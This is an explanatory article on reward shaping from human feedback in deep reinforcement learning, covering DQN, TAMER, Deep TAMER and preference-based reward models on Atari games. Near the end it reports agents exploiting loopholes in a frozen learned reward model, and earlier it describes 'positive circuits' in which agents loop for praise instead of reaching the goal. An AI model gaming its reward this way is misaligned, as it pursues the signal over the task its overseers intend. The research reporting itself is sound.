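# Confidence Estimation and Human Feedback for Reward Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning

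## Why would a game-playing program need human feedback?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it gradually learns to favour the actions that lead to the most reward. In some tasks, rewards arrive rarely or long after the actions that earned them, and the agent may practise for millions of steps without discovering which actions were good. A person watching can often tell straight away. Reward shaping from human feedback therefore uses human judgements to give the agent an extra reward. A person judges some of the agent's behaviour, a neural network learns to predict those judgements, and the predictions determine the extra reward as the agent practises. Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) tested one such method, FRESH (Feedback-based REward SHaping), on two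 Atari video games. FRESH also estimates how confident the network is in each prediction and gives no extra reward when that confidence is low.

### States, actions and values

At each time step the agent observes a *state*, e.g. the current screen of a game, and chooses an *action*, such as a joystick movement. The environment responds with a new state and a reward. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*. A good policy has to look beyond the next reward, so the quantity to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from the present time *t* to the end of the game at time *T*:

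$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count less. With γ = 0.99, a point 100 steps in the future is worth about 0.37 of a point now.

The *action value* Q\*(s, a) is the highest return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and plays as well as possible afterwards. An agent that knew these values would only need to pick the action with the largest one. They obey a rule known as the Bellman equation, in which *s′* is the next state and *a′* ranges over the actions available there:

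$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that follows.

A video game has far too many possible screens for a table of action values. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to estimate the values and named it the deep Q-network, or DQN. Its input is the last four screens, shrunk and turned to grey, and its output is one estimated value for each action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to explore. It stores every step (state, action, reward, next state) in a *replay buffer* that holds the latest million frames. To learn, it draws a small random batch of old steps from the buffer, calculates the right-hand side of the Bellman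 equation for each, and adjusts the network so that its estimates move towards those targets. Drawing from the buffer at random lets each experience serve in many updates and avoids batches of nearly identical consecutive screens. It also guards against a feedback loop. If the network currently gives moving left the highest estimates, fresh experience comes mostly from the left of the screen, and training on that alone could keep the agent moving left.

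DQN beat all earlier learning methods on six of the seven games that Mnih and colleagues tried, and beat an expert human player on three. The design was the same for every game, but the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on one game could not play another well.

### Atari games as a test

The games came from the Arcade Learning Environment, a software framework that turns each game into a standard reinforcement learning problem. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (*The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2012) built it around an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. The state is a screen of 160 by 210 pixels, the joystick allows 18 actions, and the reward is usually the change in score from one frame to the next. The emulator runs at up to 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times faster than the original console. Bellemare and colleagues wanted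 tasks that were varied and interesting enough to represent practical problems. They also wanted the tasks to come from an independent party, so that researchers could not, even unwittingly, design them to suit their own methods.

Atari games are also convenient for studying learned rewards because the score shows how well the agent plays. An agent whose reward comes partly or wholly from a network trained on human judgements may earn a high reward and still play badly, and in many real tasks this would be hard to detect. In an Atari game, the experimenter can read the score and compare it with published scores for random play, people and other algorithms. The experimenter can also compute artificial judgements from the score, and so test a method without recruiting anyone. The human scores need some care because those in the original paper are averages over five games by a beginner who had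 never played on the console, and Bellemare and colleagues did not offer them as an accurate measure of human ability.

### When the reward comes late

Most Atari games have a *dense reward*, which carries information at nearly every step, and *Read and Reap the Rewards* (2023) attributes much of the success of learning algorithms on Atari to this. A *sparse reward* arrives rarely or long after the actions that earned it. The agent then faces the problem of *credit assignment*, working out which of its earlier actions deserve credit or blame. Xiao and colleagues tested FRESH on two games, Bowling and Skiing, which show two forms of this problem.

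A game of Bowling lasts ten turns, with up to two rolls in each. The player moves up or down to choose a position, releases the ball, and may steer it once on its way to the pins. The Farama Foundation's *Bowling*, the game's current documentation, gives 300 as the highest possible score. Strikes, in which the first roll knocks down every pin, are hard to learn from because their points arrive at the end of the next turn, together with whatever that turn has earned. An agent that bowls a strike and then misses everything therefore gets its points straight after the miss. When training DQN, Mnih and colleagues also replaced every positive reward with +1 and every negative one with −1, because scores differ so much between games. The agent therefore receives the same reward for a turn that earns many points as for a turn that earns one.

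In Skiing, the player steers left or right down a slope and has to pass through a series of gates as fast as possible. The Farama Foundation's *Skiing* states that seconds are the only reward, with five seconds added for each missed gate. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes a reward that comes only at the end and is proportional to the time elapsed, while *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) more exactly describes a small negative reward at every step, with the penalties for missed gates added at the finish. In both accounts, the game is hard because the agent gets no feedback about the gates until the run is over, and any earlier reward reflects only the passing of time.

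Discounting makes this delay a problem. A near-optimal run takes about 500 steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a common setting, a penalty 500 steps away has less than one per cent of its full weight, so a gate missed near the top of the slope counts for almost nothing. A low γ also encourages dawdling, which delays the penalties and so reduces their weight further. A skier who slows down a great deal can take some 4,500 steps. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* therefore uses a γ of about 1 − 1/5000, at which a penalty 500 steps away keeps about 90 per cent of its weight. It also leaves out reward clipping. Clipping makes Skiing impossible to learn, because the total penalty for missed gates would count for no more than a single step of elapsed time.

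A high discount factor increases the amount of data an agent needs, because the return then depends on everything that happens in a long run and is a noisy measure of any one action. Agent57 was the first learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. Skiing was the last game where it did so, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at the console's normal speed. Badia and colleagues give Skiing scores of −17,098 for random play, −4,337 for the human benchmark and −3,272 for a perfect run.

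Delayed rewards can make learning hard even in a game much simpler than Skiing. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* with a toy game called Catch, in which the agent moves a paddle under a falling ball and earns a point for each ball caught. A standard agent learned the game easily. When they changed only the timing, giving all the points at the end of the episode, the same agent caught an average of 13 balls out of 20 after 200 million steps. Adding more balls to each episode made the results worse, because each catch became a smaller part of the final sum. Such trouble is expected in theory, because methods such as DQN pass information about a reward backwards one step at a time. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed to correct these methods' estimates can grow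 exponentially with the delay.

Human feedback is not strictly necessary. Raposo and colleagues trained a second network to find the earlier states that predict a later reward, and rewarded the agent when it reached them. Their agent matched human performance on Skiing in fewer than 1.5 billion steps with no person involved, although results varied considerably between training runs. But a person can speed up learning, because someone who understands the rules of Skiing can see a missed gate when it happens, without waiting for the finish.

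### Shaping the reward

*Reward shaping* means adding an extra reward to the environment reward to speed up or guide learning. In Skiing, for instance, the agent might get a small extra reward whenever it lines up with the next gate. The environment reward still defines the task. Only some forms of shaping are guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged.

Writing good hints by hand is harder than it looks. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an extra reward for Skiing based on the skier's horizontal distance to the two flags of the next gate. The agent learned to stop between the flags, so the researchers had to add a second reward for speed. They were specialists, and the game has only three actions. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues observe in *Deep TAMER* (2017) that few people understand both the task and machine learning well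 enough to modify a reward function effectively. Far more people can watch a game and say whether it is going well, and a network can turn their judgements into a reward.

The judgements come in several forms. In FRESH, a person watches recorded play from the replay buffer, slowed down if necessary, and labels actions as good or bad. The person can also label the state separately, answer "not sure", or skip the rest of a recording. Xiao and colleagues chose labels because they consider labels easier to give than numerical grades.

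In Deep TAMER, Warnell and colleagues' method, a person watches the agent live and gives it numerical scores, with higher scores for better behaviour. A network learns to predict the score for each state and action, and the agent always takes the action with the highest prediction. Strictly speaking, this is not reward shaping, because the agent never uses the game's own points. Fifteen minutes of this feedback were enough to train an agent for Bowling.

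The remaining form is *a choice between two clips*. Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced it to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, in a system that shows people pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour during training and asks which is better. People do not have to judge how good each clip is. But a preference for a whole clip does not identify the moment that decided it, so a form of the credit assignment problem returns.

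### Few labels, and an answer for everything

Whatever form the feedback takes, a person can judge only a tiny share of what the agent sees. Xiao and colleagues began with 500 labels for Bowling and 5,000 for Skiing, and collected more after every 30 games. The conventional algorithms they compared with FRESH had trained for more than 100 million frames. Over a run that long, 500 labels would be one for every 200,000 frames. More labels cannot close a gap this large, so the network has to generalise, that is, recognise that a new screen resembles one the person has already judged.

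The other difficulty is that a neural network produces an output for any input, however unlike its training data. The first labels in FRESH came from recordings of random play. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that random play seldom or never produced. The network still rates them, but its ratings may be arbitrary. This matters more here than in a program that sorts photographs, because the agent learns to return to whatever is rewarded. Xiao and colleagues therefore discard any prediction whose confidence falls below a threshold, which helps only if the confidence measure is reliable.

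## How can labels on single moments be extended to every step?

The most direct way to use a model that predicts a person's judgements is to let it choose the actions. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced such a system, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A human trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve of what it has just done and another to disapprove. The agent uses these key presses to learn a *feedback model*, which predicts the rating the trainer would give any action in any state. Deep TAMER, the method that learned Bowling from 15 minutes of feedback, keeps this design but uses a neural network as the model so it can work from the screen.

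### Acting on the predicted rating

Let H(s, a) stand for the trainer's rating of action *a* in state *s*, and Ĥ(s, a) for the model's prediction of it. The agent's policy is then

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a} \hat{H}(s,a)$$

The agent takes whichever action has the highest predicted rating. If the predictions in some Bowling position are 0.4 for moving up, 0.1 for releasing the ball and −0.3 for moving down, the agent moves up. Only the order of the predictions matters, so they can all be far too small and still produce the right behaviour.

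The formula contains no discount factor, no next state and no points from the game. Knox and Stone leave out the future on the grounds that the trainer has already considered it. Someone who disapproves of a badly placed Tetris piece does so because of the trouble it will cause later, so the rating already reflects the action's long-term worth. Learning then becomes ordinary supervised learning, in which a model is fitted to known answers, and information about a reward no longer has to travel backwards one step at a time as it does in DQN. In an online supplement, Knox and Stone list the changes that turn a standard reinforcement learning algorithm into TAMER. The main ones are to set the discount factor to zero, replace the reward with the human signal, always take the highest-rated action, and skip the update when the trainer has pressed nothing. Silence does not count as a rating of zero,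 because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied.

They left out the game's points so that the trainer would have full control and could teach any behaviour the model can represent. This makes the word "shaping" in their title confusing, because they use it as animal trainers do, to mean rewarding closer and closer approximations to the desired behaviour. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies both TAMER and Deep TAMER as reward replacement.

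In the original experiments, nine people trained agents to play Tetris. By the third game, their agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average, more than any earlier method had managed so soon. Some methods that search directly for a good policy eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. On Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, 19 people trained agents that outperformed a well-tuned conventional algorithm for the first five episodes, after which the algorithm matched them. Knox and Stone concluded that a human trainer gets an agent to a good policy quickly, but a well-tuned algorithm learning by itself eventually does better.

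### What the rule asks of the trainer

This depends on the trainer looking ahead. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) points out that TAMER learns a bad policy if the ratings reflect only immediate results. For example, a trainer in Skiing might approve of speed and disapprove only at the moment the skier misses a gate. By then it is too late to steer, and the model has learned nothing about the earlier turn that would have helped.

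Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that treating ratings as ordinary rewards and letting the agent add up future ones can go badly wrong, because people praise more than they blame. Of 46 trainers in earlier Tetris and Mountain Car experiments, 45 had given more positive than negative feedback in total. An agent that values future praise as much as present praise can then do best by repeating a loop that earns praise and never reaching the goal, since reaching it ends the episode and the praise. Knox and Stone call such loops *positive circuits*. When they had agents maximise the undiscounted sum of ratings predicted by models of 19 Mountain Car trainers' feedback, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance.

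Those trainers had taught agents that did not look ahead, and might have rated differently if the agents had. So Knox and Stone repeated the test in a small maze with new trainers, each teaching an agent with a single discount factor. Success again fell as the discount factor rose. The problem largely went away when the task continued after the agent reached the goal, with the agent sent back to the start. In that version, a discount factor of 0.99 worked well.

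Ignoring the future is therefore a reasonable choice for tasks that end at a goal, but the model then stores only what to do in each state, with no separate record of the task's purpose. If a wall blocks the route that the trainer taught, the agent can't use the old ratings to find another. The trainer has to "micromanage" the agent, as Knox and Stone put it.

### From the screen to a rating

TAMER's original models were linear, so each prediction was a weighted sum of features, such as numbers describing the Tetris board. Deep TAMER starts from the two most recent game screens, each a greyscale image of 160 by 160 pixels, for a total of 51,200 numbers. A thousand or so key presses from the trainer are far too few to teach a large network both what a ball looks like and which throws the trainer likes. Warnell and colleagues therefore split the learning into two parts and completed the larger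 one before the trainer gave any feedback.

They first trained an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks that learns to compress data and restore it. The encoder *f* turns the 51,200 numbers into 100, and the decoder *g*, its mirror image, tries to rebuild the screens from those 100. Training adjusts both to make the average rebuilding error over *M* recorded states as small as possible:

$$\min_{f,\,g}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \left\lVert s_i - g(f(s_i)) \right\rVert^2$$

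This step needs no human judgement, only screens, which came from an agent playing at random. The decoder is not needed afterwards. The encoder stays fixed, so its 76,035 parameters do not have to be learned from the trainer.

A small network sits on top of the encoder, with two layers of 16 units and one output for each of Bowling's four actions. That works out to only about 2,000 adjustable weights. A rating for moving up corrects the network only through the "up" output, but it also shifts the other predictions a little because all four actions share the layers beneath.

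For each pairing of a rating *h* with a step (s, a), the network is penalised by a weighted squared error:

$$\ell = w\,\bigl[\hat{H}(s,a) - h\bigr]^2$$

Because the trainer reacts late, each key press must apply to several recent steps. The weight *w* for each step is how likely it is that the trainer meant that step.

Deep TAMER also uses each rating many times. It stores every rating, together with all the steps that have a weight above zero for it, in a *feedback replay buffer*. It updates the network as soon as a new rating arrives, so that the trainer sees an effect. Every 10 steps, it also updates the network on old ratings drawn at random from the buffer. Trainers pressed a key about once every 25 steps, so in 100 steps the network had about four updates from new ratings and ten from stored ones. This buffer makes up for scarce feedback, whereas DQN's buffer mainly keeps learning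 stable.

The buffer has no size limit, and an early rating counts as much as a recent one. This could cause problems if trainers become stricter as the agent improves, which Knox and Stone thought likely. The buffer would then hold conflicting ratings, such as approval for a mediocre throw in the second minute and disapproval of a similar throw in the twelfth. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) deals with such drift by comparing only ratings given close together in time.

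### Which action did the trainer mean?

Suppose a trainer presses the approval key at time *t*ᶠ, and consider a step that lasted from *t*ˢ to *t*ᵉ. Deep TAMER assumes some probability distribution for the trainer's delay, with density *f*delay, and sets the weight of the step to the probability that the delay points back to it:

$$w = \int_{t^f - t^e}^{\,t^f - t^s} f_{\text{delay}}(t)\,dt$$

Warnell and colleagues chose a uniform distribution, which makes every delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds equally likely and gives a density of 1/3.8 per second. The game ran at about 20 steps per second, so each step lasted about 0.05 seconds. A step two seconds before the key press therefore gets a weight of 0.05/3.8, or about 0.013. A step one second before gets the same weight, and a step five seconds before gets none. Elsewhere in the paper the lower limit is 0.28 seconds, which raises the weight only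 from 0.0132 to 0.0134.

A window of 3.8 seconds holds 76 steps. With a key press every 25 steps, the windows overlap, and a typical step falls inside about three of them. Isolated key presses thus become ratings for nearly every step of the session. Most of these ratings land on steps that the trainer was not thinking about, and the method relies on averaging to sort them out. If the network treats a group of steps as the same situation, the squared error is smallest when its prediction equals the weighted average of their ratings:

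$$\hat{H} = \frac{\sum_j w_j h_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose approval counts as +1 and disapproval as −1, and all labels have equal weight. If releasing the ball from a certain height came before eight approvals and two disapprovals, the prediction for that step settles at 0.6. If releasing it from a worse height came before three approvals and seven disapprovals, the prediction is −0.4. A step that occurs as often before good throws as before bad ones gets a prediction near the middle. This works if the agent bowls enough different throws to distinguish good decisions from bad ones. If it always made the same pointless movement before a good throw, the movement would get the same credit as the throw.

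The original TAMER compared the rating with the weighted sum of the predictions for all steps in the window, so one excellent action could account for the whole rating. Deep TAMER instead pushes the prediction for each step individually towards the full rating. Warnell and colleagues thought this better matched what trainers mean, but they did not test the change separately.

Warnell and colleagues tested the shape of the delay distribution. Knox and Stone had suggested a gamma distribution, which peaks within the first half second and then falls quickly. Agents learned better with a uniform distribution (nine trainers) than with the gamma (eight trainers). Warnell and colleagues attributed this to people waiting to see how many pins fell, so that their key presses came two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The way the two distributions assign credit supports this explanation.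 The gamma distribution gives about one per cent of the credit to steps more than two seconds old, while the uniform distribution gives them just over half.

The right window therefore depends on what the trainer is waiting to see, so a value that suits one task may fail on another. For Mountain Car, where an action's effect shows almost immediately, Knox and Stone had used delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, also note that reported windows differ between studies. The choice may matter less once the window is roughly right. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026) tried windows of 0.3, 0.6 and 1 second in a navigation task, using a method that learns mainly from demonstrations. The agent succeeded in 69, 71 and 76 per cent of cases respectively, but the standard deviations were around 45 percentage points over five training runs, so the differences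 may be due to chance.

### Fifteen minutes of Bowling

Nine people trained Deep TAMER agents in Warnell and colleagues' main experiment. Each first played two games of Bowling, to provide a score to compare with the agent's, and then practised giving feedback for ten minutes. The researchers then reset the agent, and the trainer taught it from scratch for 15 minutes, giving on the order of 1,000 ratings. Nine people also trained agents with the original linear TAMER, using the same screens and procedure.

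After seven minutes, the average score of the Deep TAMER agents passed the trainers' own average. By the end, it had also passed the score of the professional games tester whom researchers commonly use as the human benchmark for Atari. Six of the nine agents played better than the person who had trained them, and the other three played about as well. Xiao and colleagues put the final average at around 180 points. Warnell and colleagues give the highest possible score as 270, reasoning that the game allows no extra balls after the tenth turn, whereas the Farama Foundation gives 300. Linear TAMER, Double DQN and A3C learned nothing useful in the same time. Double DQN and A3C, two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, still play Bowling badly after 50 to 100 million steps.

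An agent can outperform its trainer because anyone can see whether the pins fell, but hitting them takes a steady hand and good timing. A program can also repeat a successful throw exactly. The trainers were near-beginners who had played only two games, so the professional's score is harder to beat.

The result is impressive for 15 minutes of work, though that time excludes the random play and the training of the autoencoder. Deep TAMER also differs from linear TAMER in its encoder, small nonlinear network, error formula and replay buffer. Warnell and colleagues blame TAMER's failure on its linear model, which is plausible because a weighted sum of raw pixels cannot easily express where the ball is in relation to the pins. But the experiment cannot show how much each of the other changes contributed. They also tested only Bowling, a favourable game because every turn starts with the same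 lane and a full set of pins, so a good throw in the first turn is likely to be good in the other nine.

Nine trainers is not a small group for this field. Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024) observe in *CREW* that most studies of people working with AI agents had tested fewer than ten people, usually fewer than five, or only the researchers themselves. They recruited 50 people, who used a version of Deep TAMER to train agents on tasks that included a modified Bowling game.

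### How far a rating reaches

When a trainer approves of one throw, the update also changes the predictions for other screens. This is called generalisation, and the size of each change depends mostly on how similar that screen's 100-number code is to the rated screen's. Knox and Stone advise builders of TAMER agents to choose models that generalise broadly to unseen states. But with broad generalisation, a rating that was right for one screen can worsen the prediction for another that only looks similar.

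In Deep TAMER, the encoder determines which screens count as similar, but it was trained to reconstruct screens, not to pick out what matters in the game. The ball covers very few of the 25,600 pixels on a screen, so an encoder could leave it out with almost no increase in reconstruction error. The small network could then never learn to react to the ball, however good the feedback. In Bowling, the encoder's 100 numbers evidently kept enough information, but a game with many small moving objects might be harder. The encoder was also trained only on random play and does not change afterwards, so it may poorly represent screens that appear only when the agent plays well.

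The ratings cover only what the agent has done. Suppose the trainer has approved of releases from heights of 40 and 50 pixels. For a release from 45, a value between those two ratings is a sensible guess. For a release from 90, with no rated throw nearby, the prediction depends on whatever weights the network ended up with. Similarly, if the agent has always moved up in a certain position, the prediction for moving down there comes entirely from ratings given in other positions. Deep TAMER outputs a single number per action, so a prediction based on fifty key presses can't be distinguished from one based on none.

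A trainer who is watching can correct some of these errors. If the model overrates a bad action, the agent takes it, the trainer disapproves, and the prediction falls until another action has the highest rating. Knox and Stone rely on this for exploration, and found that their agents did not need to take random actions as DQN does. But if the model underrates a good action, the agent does not take it, so the trainer cannot approve of it. A trainer who knows that the better action exists can disapprove of everything else until the agent tries it, as the instructions for the Tetris experiment suggested.

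Once the trainer leaves, nothing corrects the predictions. A Deep TAMER agent that keeps playing Bowling, for example, learns nothing from its scores. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) addresses this by training an agent on both the trainer's feedback and the environment reward.

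## How can comparisons between clips produce a reward?

Watching the agent live, as a Deep TAMER trainer does, is practical for 15 minutes of Bowling, but most deep reinforcement learning on Atari takes tens of millions of steps, far more than anyone could watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore let the agent practise at full speed and showed people only a small sample of its play, as pairs of short clips. For each pair, a person picks the better clip. A neural network called the *reward model* learns from these choices to give a reward at every step, and the agent learns to maximise that reward without seeing the game's score.

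The agent plays and improves its policy using the current reward model. At the same time, the system sends pairs of clips from recent play to a person, and the reward model trains on the answers collected so far. On Atari, each clip lasts 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. The person can choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell", in which case the system discards the pair.

Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm compared the clips. They played each game for five minutes and then picked the clip "in which better things happen". They were told to judge only what they saw and to ignore how many lives the agent had left or which level it had reached. This is almost the reverse of TAMER, in which Knox and Stone rely on the trainer to think ahead so the agent does not have to. With clip comparisons, the agent, which uses a discount factor of 0.99, has to work out which earlier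 actions lead to the events that people judge.

### From a choice to a reward

Let r̂(s) be the reward that the model gives to state *s*, which on Atari is the last four screens. The model adds up these rewards over each clip and turns the two sums into a probability that the person prefers clip 1 (σ¹) to clip 2 (σ²):

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{s\in\sigma^1}\hat{r}(s)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_{s\in\sigma^1}\hat{r}(s)\right)+\exp\left(\sum_{s\in\sigma^2}\hat{r}(s)\right)}$$

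This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores. Chess ratings work similarly. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Suppose the rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. The predicted chance that the person prefers the first is e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73 per cent. Only the difference between the sums matters, so sums of 12 and 11 would give the same chance.

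Training adjusts the network to make the actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair *i* in the set *D* of answers, let *p*ᵢ be the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip, and let *y*ᵢ record the actual choice: 1 for the first clip, 0 for the second, and one half for a tie. The quantity to minimise is the *cross-entropy loss*:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{i\in D}\bigl[\,y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\bigr]$$

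In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person prefers the first clip and 1.31 if they prefer the second. A surprising answer therefore changes the network more than an expected one.

People sometimes press the wrong key even when the better clip is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10 per cent of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability to 0.9P̂ + 0.05. The 73 per cent becomes about 71 per cent. The correction matters more when the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1. If the two sums differ by 10, a single contrary answer adds 10.0 to the loss without the correction but only 3.0 with it, so one mistake distorts the rewards less.

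### How a label on a clip reaches each frame

A single answer does not show which moment decided the choice. In the example above, if the person prefers the first clip, the loss pushes the reward of every step in that clip up and the reward of every step in the other clip down, all by the same amount. That amount is proportional to the 27 per cent by which the prediction fell short.

Fitting one network to many pairs of clips lets it distinguish between moments within a clip. In Pong, a screen with the ball in the middle of the court appears about as often in preferred clips as in rejected ones, so the increases and decreases in its reward roughly cancel. A screen with the ball behind the opponent's paddle appears mostly in preferred clips, so its reward rises.

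Suppose, as a simplified case, that one clip has 24 uneventful steps and one in which the agent scores, while the other has 25 uneventful steps, and people prefer the first clip in 90 per cent of such pairs. The 24 uneventful steps cancel in the difference between the sums, leaving only the difference in reward between the scoring step and one uneventful step to explain the preference. With the correction for random answers, that difference must be ln 17, or about 2.8.

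In real clips, the screens just before a point also appear mostly in preferred clips, so they gain reward too. This makes the reward's timing less precise, but it can help the agent by rewarding it a little earlier. Christiano and colleagues suggest this is why, on simulated robots, agents trained with 1,400 synthetic labels (choices a program makes by comparing the true reward in the two clips) did slightly better than agents given the true reward.

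The comparisons leave the overall level of the rewards undetermined, because adding the same number to every step changes both clips' totals equally. In a game that ends, that number could affect the agent's behavior a great deal, since a positive reward at every step would encourage it to keep the game going. Christiano and colleagues hid all game endings from the agent, so it experienced one continuous game. They did this because endings give away information about the task, but hiding them also makes the added constant harmless. They then normalized the rewards to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05.

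Clips were more useful than single frames, which would have needed many more comparisons to give the same results in tests on the simulated robots. A longer clip gave the model more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time to understand what was happening in a clip, plus additional time in proportion to its length. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clips for which this start-up time no longer made up most of the time spent on a comparison.

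### Seven games without the score

The Atari test used the same seven games as the original DQN paper. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score on the screen, along with the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, so that the reward model could not infer the reward from these displays. They trained the agents with A2C, a variant of A3C, for 50 million steps. The first 500 comparisons came from an untrained agent, and the rate of new comparisons fell as training went on.

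With 3,300 synthetic labels, agents matched or nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong. In Seaquest and Qbert, they learned more slowly but eventually came near that level. In Breakout and Space Invaders, they improved a lot but never matched the agents trained on the true reward. They often passed the first level of Space Invaders, and scored about 20 in Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.

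In Enduro, a driving game, A3C learns badly even from the true reward, because random driving rarely overtakes another car. Synthetic labels did not help, but human labels brought the agent to a level comparable to DQN's, because people preferred clips in which the car made any progress towards overtaking. On most of the other games, 5,500 human labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, though each game had only one run trained on human labels.

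The 5,500 comparisons cover at most 275,000 steps of play, about 0.5 per cent of the agent's experience. Contractors spent three to five seconds on each comparison, or about five hours in total. Christiano and colleagues estimated that this labour would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing, and concluded that further savings in human time would soon matter little.

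### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons can only teach the agent about things it has already done. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tried to get around this by starting from recordings of an expert player. They dropped one of the seven games, Space Invaders, because they had no recordings of it. They also added three games in which an agent has to explore a long way to find points, namely Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

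Their agent is a form of DQN that first learns to imitate the expert. During later training, the expert's recordings stay in the replay buffer, and an extra term in the loss keeps the expert's actions valued above the alternatives. The buffer stores no rewards. The current reward model calculates them each time the agent draws a batch of old steps, so the agent does not learn from outdated rewards.

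Ibarz and colleagues compared four set-ups:

- imitation of the expert, with no comparisons;
- comparisons alone, as in the earlier work but with DQN;
- demonstrations and comparisons;
- demonstrations and comparisons, plus automatic labels that prefer a clip of the expert to a clip of the agent's early play.

Each set-up that used comparisons ran with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 labels, most of them synthetic. In the full schedule, the automatic labels added 1,000 pairs without taking any human time.

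Combining demonstrations with only about 1,000 comparisons beat imitation in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations helped greatly in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Qbert, and a fifth of them, typically one playthrough, gave much of the benefit. They hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played rather poorly.

The table gives approximate scores after 50 million steps with synthetic labels. The A3C agents had 5,500 labels and the others 6,800. The column for comparisons and demonstrations includes the automatic labels.

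| Game | Comparisons only, A3C | Comparisons only, DQN | Comparisons and demonstrations | True reward and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Qbert | 13,000 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |
| Hero | – | – | 35,000 | 106,000 |
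| Montezuma's Revenge | – | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | – | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |

The first two columns use the same kind of reward model and differ mainly in the learning algorithm, yet one scores far higher in BeamRider and the other in Enduro. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the reward model is poor. The agents in the last column had a large advantage because they saw the true reward at every step, whereas the comparisons covered less than one per cent of the other agents' experience.

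Comparisons alone failed in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because an agent that starts from random play almost never earns a point there. If neither clip contains any points, the synthetic labeller labels them a tie. A reward model trained only on ties fits them perfectly by giving every screen the same reward, so the agent can't learn which actions are better. Its next clips also contain no points, and more labels do not help. Recordings of an expert end this cycle by taking the agent to places where clips differ. But in Private Eye, adding comparisons to the recordings made the agent perform much worse than imitation alone, unless the automatic labels also marked the expert's screens as good.

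### Replacing the score

Both of these systems replace the game's reward with a learned one. Xiao and colleagues instead add a learned reward to the game's reward, so a FRESH agent still earns the game's points when the feedback network is wrong.

Replacing the built-in reward with one learned from comparisons makes it possible to teach behaviors for which no score exists. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour. They also used about 1,300 comparisons to teach an Enduro agent to drive level with other cars, although the game's own score rewards passing them.

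The agent's goal leaves out anything the comparisons don't convey, such as how much better one clip is than another. A clip worth 11 points and a clip worth 100 get the same label when each is compared with a clip worth 10. The model can learn the difference only if it happens to see other pairs that link the values in between. In Seaquest, a submarine game, Ibarz and colleagues found that the reward model gave too little reward for collecting divers and bringing them to the surface, compared with shooting enemies. The agent never learned to come up for air, which helps explain why the table shows 500 points, against 12,400 with the true reward. The learned reward can also contain loopholes. An agent trained from scratch on a finished, frozen reward model sometimes found them and raised its predicted reward while its real score collapsed.

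### Rankings and ratings

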